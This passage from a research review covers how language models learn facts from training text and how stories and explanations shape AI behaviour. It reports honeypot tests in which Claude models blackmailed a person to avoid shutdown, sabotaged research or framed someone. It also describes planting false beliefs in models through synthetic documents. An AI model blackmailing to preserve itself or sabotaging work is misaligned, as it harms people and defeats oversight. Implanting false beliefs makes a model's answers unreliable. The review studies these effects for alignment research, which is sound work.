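There are other reasons to be cautious about the 0.86. The same language model wrote the training and test facts, and the belief rate was lower on false claims from two public datasets. When the larger Qwen3.6-27B was trained on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, about 90 per cent of its answers followed the fact, but at most 20 per cent did so without citing the prompt. The larger model had mostly learned to follow the tags, so the method may work less well on more capable models.

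### Why poor fit can have stronger and weaker effects

Sun and colleagues found that the more surprising a text was, the more it affected unrelated answers, while Slocum and colleagues found that the less plausible a claim was, the less firmly it held. These findings can both be true if training adds a new tendency without removing the old knowledge. Training has to change the model a lot to make a very improbable answer probable, and part of that change affects prompts where the new answer doesn't belong. The old answer, learned from thousands of pretraining texts, remains in the weights and returns when a prompt makes it more likely, as it did when the model had to criticise the inverse cube law.

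However, this explanation remains a conjecture, because surprise and implausibility are slightly different kinds of poor fit and none of these studies measured both priming and robustness on the same claims.

Slocum and colleagues also measured spill-over. In one run, they taught a model that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results. Models trained only on synthetic documents asserting a claim sometimes brought it up in unrelated answers, such as advice on a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in web text and starting every synthetic document with a fixed marker made this much rarer, though still somewhat more common than in the original model. Using 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also reduced it, but weakened the model's agreement with the claim. Extra documents strengthen agreement most for egregious claims, so someone who wants a model to maintain such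 a claim will probably have to accept more spill-over or do more to prevent it.

A model learned an absurd law of gravity and used it in calculations, so the strong claim is false if "fit" means plausibility. However, the law had a familiar structure, and the documents explained it in ordinary scientific prose. The familiar structure and style may have helped the model learn the law, but these experiments did not vary either one.

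## Experiments that vary the wording, repetition and order of facts

Most of the fine-tuning experiments so far compared different kinds of fact, such as plausible and absurd ones. Other experiments kept the facts fixed and varied the wording, order or repetition of the text that states them. These changes do not alter how plausible a fact is, so any effect they have must come from something else.

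### One biography or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created biographies of 100,000 invented people, which Zucchet and colleagues later adapted. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, in that order. The first sentence names the person, and the rest use a pronoun.

Researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on one biography per person, repeating each about 540 times, until it could complete the biographies almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as which company Anya Briar Forger worked for, and tested it on the same questions about the other half. It answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the other half correctly, although it had memorised their biographies too. A larger model, more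 repetitions and other fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem.

Changing the biographies did affect accuracy. The table shows accuracy on questions about the second half of the people. Every version in which the questions came after the biographies used the same training settings.

| Text used in the first stage | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7 |
| One biography, sentences in one random order | 4.4 |
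| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five differently worded biographies, fixed order | 41 |
| Five differently worded biographies, random order | 96.6 |
| One biography, fixed order, with the questions mixed in from the start | 86.6 |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a nearly linear probe to predict an attribute, such as the employer, from the model's activations just before each of the six attributes appears. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the probe predicted the employer no better than chance until the last word before it, when its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was nearly 100 per cent accurate as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

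In a fixed biography, the employer always follows the same birth date, birthplace, university and subject. The model can therefore predict the employer from all of these together, without linking it to the name alone. A question supplies only the name, so the model lacks most of the cues it learned to use. When the facts are shuffled, only the name always comes before the employer. The results for birth dates support this explanation. The birth date comes straight after the name in the fixed biographies, and the model answered 33 per cent of questions about it correctly, far above its average.

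Accuracy also depended on when the model saw the questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the first stage, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 per cent, even with only one biography per person. The model first learned facts from the questions and then gradually connected the biographies to them, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass a test.

These models began with random weights, so they had no prior knowledge of how people write about people. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li included several biographies for only some of the people, whom they call celebrities. The model also became much better at answering questions about the others, who had one biography each. It evidently learned from the varied text about celebrities to attach facts to names. Ordinary pretraining exposes a language model to varied text about many people, so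 a single wording should handicap it less than the 9.7 per cent figure suggests.

### The reversal curse

Varied wording doesn't help with every kind of question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The name came first for one group of celebrities, and the description came first for another. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the models examples of facts that can be reversed.

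The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, did well on new questions only if they followed the order of the training sentences.

| Order in training | Question in the same order (% correct) | Question in the reverse order (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Berglund and colleagues also found that, given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. The result was the same with other model sizes, other training settings and a dataset of 40,000 examples. Models could easily reverse a sentence when it was in the prompt rather than in the training data.

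Next-token training offers a fairly simple explanation. For a sentence that puts the name first, the loss splits into two parts:

loss = −log P(name) − log P(description | name)

The second part trains the model to produce the description after the name. A reversed question depends on P(name | description), which doesn't appear in the loss at all. For a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the two would be connected:

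P(name | description) = P(description | name) × P(name) / P(description)

If such a reasoner came to link a film that strongly to one director, it would also become more likely to name her when asked who directed the film. But a language model computes the two probabilities separately, from different inputs, so on the similarity account, raising one need not raise the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update changes the model's representation of the name to include information about the description, but leaves its representation of the description mostly unchanged.

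They also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

Later work supports this explanation by changing how models are trained. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides, scored about 80 per cent on one reversal task, compared with 0 per cent for Llama. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact, and found large gains on reversal tasks (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes a way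 to change the training data without reversing any of it. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on about half of the reversal tasks, but it also learned a shortcut that the researchers could not fully remove.

The celebrities were also an unusually hard case. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that Berglund's team paired names and descriptions at random so that the pairs would not overlap with the pretraining data. The model therefore had no other knowledge that could help it name the director when given the film.

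### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues examined how much such supporting knowledge matters. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or placed the same documents in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to several possible answers.

On the invented celebrities, the model was almost always right about reversals when the documents were in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than random guessing among the four names, which would have been right a quarter of the time. It had not learned which name fitted the description, and it preferred names that had come last in other training sentences, whatever the question.

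The results were less extreme for the hierarchy of nonsense categories, in which dogs are "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, more than chance would explain. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other statements gave the model another way to infer them. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it has more than one reason to connect eagles with birds. This fits the idea that a new fact generalises better when it belongs to a coherent body of knowledge. But the model learned most of that knowledge during the same fine-tuning, and the researchers did not test whether the reversals would fail without the supporting statements.

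The prompt still gave better results in most of these tests. Its advantage was large for syllogisms, where the model has to combine two statements, and very small for categories about which the documents stated only one fact. Fine-tuning was better on some tests for a smaller version of Gemini.

Prior knowledge also seems to affect how well a model uses its prompt. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy on reversals with the documents in the prompt fell substantially. They present this result as preliminary, but it means that accuracy with documents in the prompt can vary with the text.

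Because the model reasoned better from text in its prompt than from text it was fine-tuned on, Lampinen and colleagues used it to write extra training text. They had it rephrase and reverse single sentences. They also put the whole training set in the prompt and had it infer what followed from one document combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original text and these inferences improved results throughout, often beyond those from the prompt. The added text states conclusions that were only implicit in the documents, without bringing in outside evidence.

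The instruction included an example in which "trillips are taller than zax" becomes "zax are shorter than trillips", so the new training text probably contained many of the reversed statements covered by the test. That makes the method useful, but the gain on reversals doesn't show that fine-tuning had become better at reversing facts.

In another experiment with the nonsense hierarchy, fine-tuning worked better when each rephrasing was a separate training example than when several appeared in the same document. If a document has just said that gruds are abmes, the next sentence saying the same thing is easy to predict, so the model learns little from it. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies had a similar problem, because the model could use the earlier sentences to help predict the employer and did not have to predict it from the name alone.

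### Writing facts one at a time

These experiments tested facts soon after training. O'Neill and colleagues also examined how well models retain a fact when they later learn others. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and invented facts that mostly conflict with ordinary knowledge, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

The experiments compared two kinds of training text. *Repeated statement* training repeated the same sentence in two formats. *Varied example* training used 24 different examples, which reworded the fact, asked and answered questions about it, described one of its consequences, or contrasted it with the usual rule.

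They then asked new questions, some of which required only the fact and others its use. One was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model had to conclude that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the melting rule but failed to apply it. The difference between the two scores shows how often the model could state a fact without using it correctly:

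accuracy gap = lenient accuracy − strict accuracy

The gap was 26 to 28 percentage points after training on repeated statements, and 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. This result held for both model sizes with LoRA, and for the smaller model with full fine-tuning. The original model answered 4 per cent of the questions correctly under lenient grading, and 91 per cent when the fact was in its prompt, so the questions were hard to guess but not too hard in general.

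The difference was more striking when the researchers trained a model on twenty facts in succession and tested it on the first nineteen. Strict accuracy was 1 per cent with repeated statements and 46 per cent with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, it was 2.9 and 36.8 per cent respectively.

They also tried distillation, in which the model trains to match the answers of a copy that has the fact in its prompt. When the copy wrote all its answers in advance, accuracy on the earlier facts was 13 per cent. When the model being trained wrote the answers and the copy supplied the probabilities, accuracy rose to 27 or 31 per cent, depending on the loss. Training directly on the varied examples still worked best.

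### Why the later facts matter most

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether later training disturbs a fact less when the model has learned it from varied examples. They trained a model on one of 24 original facts and then on the same ten later facts, independently varying the text for the original fact and for the later ones. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact at the end of training.

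| Text for the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements (%) | Later facts as varied examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by an average of 37.6 points (95 per cent interval 28.9 to 46.3). Using them for the original fact changed accuracy by −2.4 points (−9.2 to 4.1). Varied examples therefore made a new fact more usable and protected the facts that came before it, but did not noticeably protect the new fact itself.

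The size of the weight changes may explain much of this. O'Neill and colleagues note that 24 steps on one sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples. Identical examples keep moving the weights in much the same direction, while the changes from varied examples partly cancel out. Suppose all steps have the same length and the directions of any two varied steps have a similarity of 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Twenty-four identical steps then move the weights 24 step lengths, but 24 varied steps move them only about 11.6. Larger changes tend to cause more forgetting, so varied text may protect old facts simply because it changes the weights less. The researchers did not control for this, but they could do so by stopping the repeated training once it had moved the weights as far as the varied training did.

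One experiment tested whether the updates for different facts overlapped too much. A penalty that pushed successive LoRA updates into separate directions reduced their average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was practically the same with the penalty (46.7 per cent) as without it (44.4 per cent). But the overlap was already tiny without the penalty, so the test could hardly have shown a large benefit from reducing it.

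A model that fails every question about a fact may still retain something of it. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of one sentence stating each fact and calculated how much of the original gain remained:

remaining share = (log P now − log P before learning) / (log P just after learning − log P before learning)

If a sentence had a log-probability of −60 before training, −10 just after it and −25 at the end, 35 of the 50 points gained would remain, or 70 per cent. In the runs with repeated statements, there were 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact after learning all twenty facts, and the median share of the gain that remained in these cases was 69 per cent. About the same percentage of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The later fact seems to have displaced the earlier one in the model's answers without removing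 all trace of it from the weights.

The remaining gain in the sentence's probability doesn't show that a better question would have recovered the older fact. It was measured on only one sentence, and training on several invented facts might also make other sentences in the same style more probable. Measuring the gain for similar sentences that the model never trained on would show how much of it is specific to the fact.

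Even training on varied examples damaged the model's general abilities. After twenty facts, its accuracy on a mixture of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting tasks had fallen from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent. When the researchers put the learned facts back in the prompt, the model answered 77.4 per cent of the harder questions correctly, so it had not simply lost the ability to reason from a fact. Still, the method isn't ready for regular updates, because it reduces general ability so much after twenty facts.

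### Rewriting a text before training on it

Most real documents state a fact once, and few people would write 24 versions by hand, but a language model can. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) tried this at large scale in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, letting the model choose how to rewrite each document. The model first proposes ways to study the text, such as arranging events on a timeline, making up questions or comparing a concept with a related one. It then applies each proposal to produce new text, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the result.

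They tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B on questions about obscure details in Wikipedia articles and about companies' financial reports. Each rewriting method produced about four billion words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
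| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, without a description of the test | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, with a description of the test | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

On the Wikipedia questions, training with Active Reading matched having the document in the prompt. This is a weak comparison because the base model was poor at using documents. A larger model trained to follow instructions answered 90.6 per cent of the questions correctly with the document in its prompt. On the financial questions, many of which require reasoning, having the document in the prompt still worked far better than Active Reading.

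Lin and colleagues point out that every major model was pretrained on these Wikipedia articles several times, so some of the improvement may come from making facts the model had already encoded easier to retrieve.

The method needs a lot of text. The Wikipedia questions draw on about 0.1 per cent of the encyclopedia's six million articles, so four billion words is more than half a million for each article used. When the researchers added other articles to the training set, accuracy on the original questions dropped. They recovered it by raising the learning rate and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text, although they don't know why the ordinary text helped. For the whole of Wikipedia, they generated a trillion tokens and trained on eight trillion in total, including repetitions and ordinary text. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3 to 23.5 per cent. Llama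 3.1 405B, a model about fifty times the size, scored 17.1 per cent.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used a more fixed procedure called EntiGraph. A model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes about how pairs and triples of them are related. From 265 articles and short books, GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the originals. Training on this text improved Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 80 per cent as much as giving it access to the documents during the test. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the quantity of EntiGraph text doubled, whereas adding more simple rephrasings of the documents soon brought little further benefit.

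### Does variety link facts or cover the test?

Varied text might help because it connects a new fact to things the model already knows. It might also help simply because 24 examples, or four billion words, are likely to include something close to the test questions.

Several controls count against the second explanation. The varied examples included consequences of the fact, which could have given away some answers, so O'Neill and colleagues also trained on 24 examples that only stated or reworded the fact. After 192 training steps, the accuracy gap was still only 5.4 points with these examples, compared with 27.4 points with repeated statements. Repeating the statement for 192 steps instead of 24 did not consistently improve accuracy on the harder questions, so a lack of training doesn't explain the gap either.

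To measure coverage, Lin and colleagues had a second model judge whether the generated text contained the answer to each of 100 questions. Generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the answers than Active Reading did, but led to lower accuracy. Telling the model what the test would be like also made little difference. The most effective methods produced text with less repeated wording, which suggests that variety itself matters, but this is only a correlation across four methods that also differ in format and in how much they explain.

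Training text may have to vary in the respect that a question tests, though it doesn't have to contain the question itself. Berglund and colleagues' thirty paraphrases all kept the same order and didn't help models answer reversed questions. Paraphrased statements barely helped Jang and colleagues' models to answer requests in list form.

There is less evidence that variety helps by linking a fact to existing knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had no earlier knowledge to link to, and the attributes in the biographies were largely independent of each other. Even so, repeating the same six sentences in five orders raised accuracy to 70 per cent. Variety can therefore help a model attach a fact to the name instead of to the words around it, without any connection to prior knowledge.

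One result from Lin and colleagues does suggest that prior knowledge matters. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 66.3 per cent after training on its own text, but 62.3 per cent after training on text from a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model also did better with its own text, at 77.1 per cent compared with 71.5. The researchers suggest that models may learn best from text close to what they already know. But the larger model's text could simply be better written, which would explain its result, and the smaller model's four-point difference needs to be replicated before it counts as strong evidence.

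A researcher could separate the two explanations by writing 24 varied texts that compare Zorvathine with iron, mercury and other familiar metals, and 24 equally varied texts that compare it with invented metals. Neither set would include the conclusions being tested. If the model used the fact better after training on the first set, links to existing knowledge would be helping beyond the effect of variety alone.

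## Experiments with stories, explanations and coherent documents

A new fact can appear in a list, in a textbook chapter or in a story about the person who discovered it. Stories are a popular way of teaching people, so they might also help language models, which have trained on many of them. But "narrative" can mean at least four things, and experiments with stories usually change several at once.

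The word "story" can refer to simple, readable prose, like that of a children's book. It can mean a coherent account in which one event leads to another. It can also mean a realistic setting, as when a false claim about baking appears in a trade magazine rather than as a bare statement, or characters who act for reasons that the text explains. A text can have some of these features without the others. A court report may link its events carefully in prose that is hard to read, and a fable may have characters with clear motives but no realistic setting.

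### Readable prose

Models with around 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, can rarely write more than a few words of coherent English, even after long training. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English itself was too hard for such models or whether their training text covered too much. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. To vary the stories, they included in each request a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 basic words, along with features such as dialogue or a bad ending. A request with "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" produced a story about a girl whose roof falls in on her decorations.

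Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained only on these stories, wrote several paragraphs of fluent and mostly consistent text. In one test, Lily likes cats and dogs, her mother refuses to let her have a dog, and the model has to continue "so instead she asked". A model with 33 million parameters wrote "her dad for a cat", while GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote a continuation with a Chihuahua despite the mother's refusal.

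Eldan and Li designed the stories to reduce the breadth and diversity of the training text. Other researchers often attributed the result to the childlike language. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested that explanation in *Readability ≠ Learnability* (2025). They rebuilt the dataset with an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same template and children's vocabulary. They also made a version for adults, with the same kinds of story feature but vocabulary from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. The table compares these datasets with FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web text. The first measure estimates the American school grade needed to read the text, and the second is a coherence rating by a larger Llama model.

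| Training text | Reading level (school grade) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 2.4 | 90.1 |
| Rebuilt children's stories | 2.2 | 89.5 |
| Adult stories | 9.6 | 94.4 |
| Web text | 10.7 | 77.4 |

The researchers trained each small model from scratch on ten passes through about a billion tokens of one kind of text, then had it continue excerpts it had not trained on. The models learned to write coherently even from harder prose. When continuing adult stories, a 33-million-parameter model trained on such stories was about as coherent as Llama-3.1-70B. Models trained on adult stories also became coherent sooner than those trained on children's stories, scoring above 85 after the first pass through the data. Part of this lead probably arose because the adult stories were themselves more coherent. A score of 85 is 90 per cent of the adult stories' own score, while 90 per cent of the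 children's stories' score is only about 81.

To allow for such differences, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick divided the coherence of a model's output by that of its training text:

learnability = coherence of the model's text / coherence of its training text

The best predictor they found for this ratio was how repetitive the training text was. They measured repetition by counting the different n-grams (runs of n tokens) in a sample. "The dog ran and the dog sat" contains six pairs of neighbouring words but only five different pairs, because "the dog" occurs twice. All the machine-written datasets had relatively few different n-grams and a learnability close to 1. The web text had many more and a clearly lower learnability, although it was about as hard to read as the adult stories.

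This is good evidence that readability doesn't explain learnability, but weaker evidence that repetition does. The datasets fall into two clusters, machine-written and web text, so any other property that separates the two would predict learnability about as well as repetition. Models also learned to write coherent historical summaries, sports articles and news reports in adult vocabulary, so neither childlike language nor short stories were necessary. However, all these texts recount events, and the machine-written datasets included no plain exposition.

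The models trained on adult stories also did badly when continuing children's stories, even though the two datasets came from nearly the same template. All the models started with random weights and the test measured coherence, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model with plenty of prior knowledge learns a new fact.

### Consistency, setting and variety

Slocum and colleagues examined such a model while developing their synthetic documents about false claims. They varied one feature of the documents at a time, often by having Claude edit an existing set.

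| What they changed | How they controlled the comparison | Effect on the model's agreement with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the description of the false world | Targeted edits to one set of poor documents | Substantial gain |
| How directly the text restates that description | Targeted edits to the same poor documents | Substantial gain |
| Realism, for example by removing placeholders such as "[Name Here]" | Targeted edits to the same poor documents | Much smaller gain |
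| People and institutions: well known, invented or none | Small edits to one set of finished documents | No difference |
| Everyday words in place of technical ones | Broader edits to the same finished documents | Somewhat lower on some tests |
| Number of different prompts used to generate the documents | 40,000 texts in every set | Little change on direct questions, large gain on tests of wider use |
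| Documents in place of plain exposition | Same number of tokens | Documents better |

Consistency here means that each document agrees with the description of the false world, not that it has a coherent plot. If some documents give the baking temperature as 450 °F and others suggest 350 °F, they train the model towards both answers, and the updates partly cancel out. Direct restatement probably helps because it gives the model more training on the claim itself. Both gains are therefore mainly evidence about the effect of content.

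In this experiment, it made no difference whether a document named real experts, invented ones or nobody. This is a problem for the Bayesian account, because a rational reader would learn more from a respected institute than from an anonymous text, and earlier work had suggested that models can also learn to give more weight to sources that look reliable. The result for everyday language is harder to interpret, because rewording the documents often made them more generic, and the test on which performance fell most was full of technical terms.

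The researchers varied the diversity of the 40,000 texts by changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the texts were all paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on the most varied documents, but much worse on questions that required connecting the claim with other knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar gap between repeated statements and varied examples.

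The comparison with plain exposition comes closest to testing a realistic setting. The expository texts explained the false claim without an invented publication or special formatting. They were shorter than the documents, so the researchers generated more of them to match the number of tokens, but the documents still worked better. This may be because the model learned most of its knowledge from texts such as articles and textbooks, so it can learn more from new text in the same form.

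But giving documents a setting also makes them more varied. A safety manual and an interview with a baker use the 450 °F figure for different purposes, while two explanations of it are likely to say much the same thing. Matching the number of tokens doesn't remove that difference. Making documents more realistic had little effect in the other comparison, so variety seems the more likely explanation, although the two comparisons started from different documents.

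Greater variety helped here, whereas the TinyStories models did best with repetitive text. Those tiny models had no prior knowledge and had to learn to write at all, which is easier from a narrow range of text. Llama 3.3 70B could already write and was learning to use the claim, so it gained little from repeated wording and more from practice in new contexts.

### Demonstrations and the reasons for them

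Whereas those experiments aimed to teach models factual claims, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) aimed to change how a model behaves. Anthropic tests its Claude models with fictional dilemmas called honeypots. In one, a model learns from company emails that a man is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In two others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of runs across the three.

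The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 responses to similar dilemmas, all showing an AI refusing to misbehave. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, for example to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instructions before training. These responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and the best set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. The results were similar when every set had exactly 8,000 responses, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

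The first kind of set also included some reasons for the AI's actions. In one response, an AI that assesses damaged ships refuses to sabotage a rival system and mentions the safety of the vessels and its own integrity. The later responses discussed ethical obligations at greater length, and the extra instructions introduced particular principles, such as arguing openly against an unjust rule while still following it. The experiment shows that the explanation accompanying an action matters, but not whether models benefit from explanation itself or from reading principles that also apply elsewhere.

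In a dataset without honeypots, the *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice brought the rate down to about 1 per cent, the same result as training on about 85 million tokens of honeypot responses. The most important step was the last, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent, so advice about dilemmas helped little unless its content was right.

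The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated test of misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, but the comparison fits the view that training on one kind of demonstration can correct the tested behaviour without improving much else.

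### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document fine-tuning, training models on texts about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. Many of the stories describe the AI's inner state and its reasons. None was written to target the honeypots, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large mixture of constitution documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

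Two comparisons give some idea of what the stories contributed. In one, a model trained on 14 million tokens of stories and then on ordinary chats misbehaved less than a model trained only on the chats. In the other, blackmail and other misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 when the researchers added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the constitution documents.

The first comparison was between adding stories and adding no text, and the second added stories to an existing set of texts, so neither tested stories against non-story texts with the same content. The blackmail rate also kept falling as the researchers enlarged their collection of documents to 350 million tokens, so another 30 million tokens of other suitable text might have lowered it too. The stories in the second comparison portrayed good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and managing self-criticism.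 The researchers think this portrayal helped but acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have been enough.

Kutasov and colleagues did match content when comparing documents with chats. Claude turned each document into a chat by writing a question that the document, lightly reworded, would answer. Models trained on the original documents recalled more facts about the constitution and invented fewer than models trained on the chats, though their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas training on chats may also teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

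Slocum and colleagues found that part of such a gap can depend on which text the training loss counts. In their experiments, invented chats worked less well than documents when the loss counted only the assistant's replies, but equally well when it also counted the user's messages. This may not explain the result for the constitution, because the reply in that experiment contained nearly the whole document.

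Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less often. This suggests that they had learned more than how to recite the text, although they had generally trained on more tokens, which could have independently improved both recall and behaviour. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had learned about the character without fully adopting it.

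The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. But the tasks in that later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so they encouraged the same kind of improvement. Later training on unrelated or conflicting tasks would be a harder test of whether the improvement lasts. All the experiments used Anthropic's own models and training methods, and the researchers warn that others may get different results.

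### Text about AI in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI has a similar effect during pretraining. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems always acted well in one model's documents and always acted badly in the other's.

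The models then answered questions that each had one good and one bad option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. There were two sets of questions, and the synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in only one set. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios like those in the documents (%) | Other scenarios (%) |
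|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus documents about bad behaviour | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus documents about good behaviour | 9 | 6 |

Documents about good behaviour changed the model's answers even in scenarios they didn't cover, and they worked better than removing text about AI. One reason may be that they often describe an AI considering a bad option and explain why the AI rejects it. Documents about bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, and only on the scenarios they covered.

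Part of the difference persisted after the researchers trained all four models to follow instructions and match people's preferences. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest answers, the model trained on documents about good behaviour chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about bad behaviour now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct a bad tendency more easily if the model has already seen clear examples of it.

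The documents also worked when added late. When the researchers added them only in the last 1 per cent of the base model's training, the final model chose the bad option 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the documents were present throughout. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text. In both cases, the model may have learned what to expect of an AI character, or persona, and then acted accordingly.

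These figures come from one training run per condition and from questions with two fixed answers. A model could do well on such questions by learning to prefer whichever option sounds more responsible, and it might behave differently when carrying out a task. The synthetic documents mixed science fiction and film summaries with research papers, news articles and textbook chapters, so we cannot tell from the main results whether fiction worked better than non-fiction.

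### Parts of a model that respond to narrative

If story form affects learning, one might expect a model to process stories partly with components that it uses less for other text. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for such components in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used short texts from 18 genres and gave each a score for "narrativity":

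narrativity = average of the ratings for agency, event sequence and world-building

Each rating runs from 1 to 5. A text scores high on agency when it follows people who act and experience things, on event sequence when it makes clear what happened and in what order, and on world-building when readers can imagine the place.

Liu and colleagues selected components whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. The clearest results came from features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many narrower signals. The researchers then switched off, or ablated, all the selected features and measured the loss on 394 other texts. The loss rose more for more narrative texts, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.86 between the rise and narrativity in the three models. Ablating the same number of random features gave a correlation close to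 zero.

The ablation also changed what the models wrote. When Llama was asked for stories, its average score for agency fell by 1.53 points, compared with 0.06 after random ablation. In one case, the researchers switched off only the features most closely related to agency and asked for a story about repairing a bicycle. The model wrote repair instructions instead.

Liu and colleagues then tested the models on standard sets of questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to switching off random features.

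| Test | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right ending for a short story (English) | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Questions about personal stories from blogs | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Elementary science questions | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Choosing true answers over common misconceptions | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| Choosing replies that stick to the supplied facts | −2.0 | −0.7 |

The features therefore matter more for following a story than for answering science questions. Their role in producing false statements is unclear, since switching them off improved results on one test and, in Gemma, worsened them on another. Switching them off also made Gemma worse at completing stories in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but had no clear effect on Llama outside English.

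Random features are a rather weak control. A typical autoencoder feature is inactive on most texts, so switching off a random one may change almost nothing, whereas the researchers chose the narrative features for their activity. The science questions are a better control, because switching off the same narrative features there did little or no harm. It is also unclear how far these features concern narrative itself. Automatic descriptions of some of them, including a Gemma feature with a correlation of 0.86, mention only punctuation and sentence endings. Some of the features may respond to the style in which people usually write stories.

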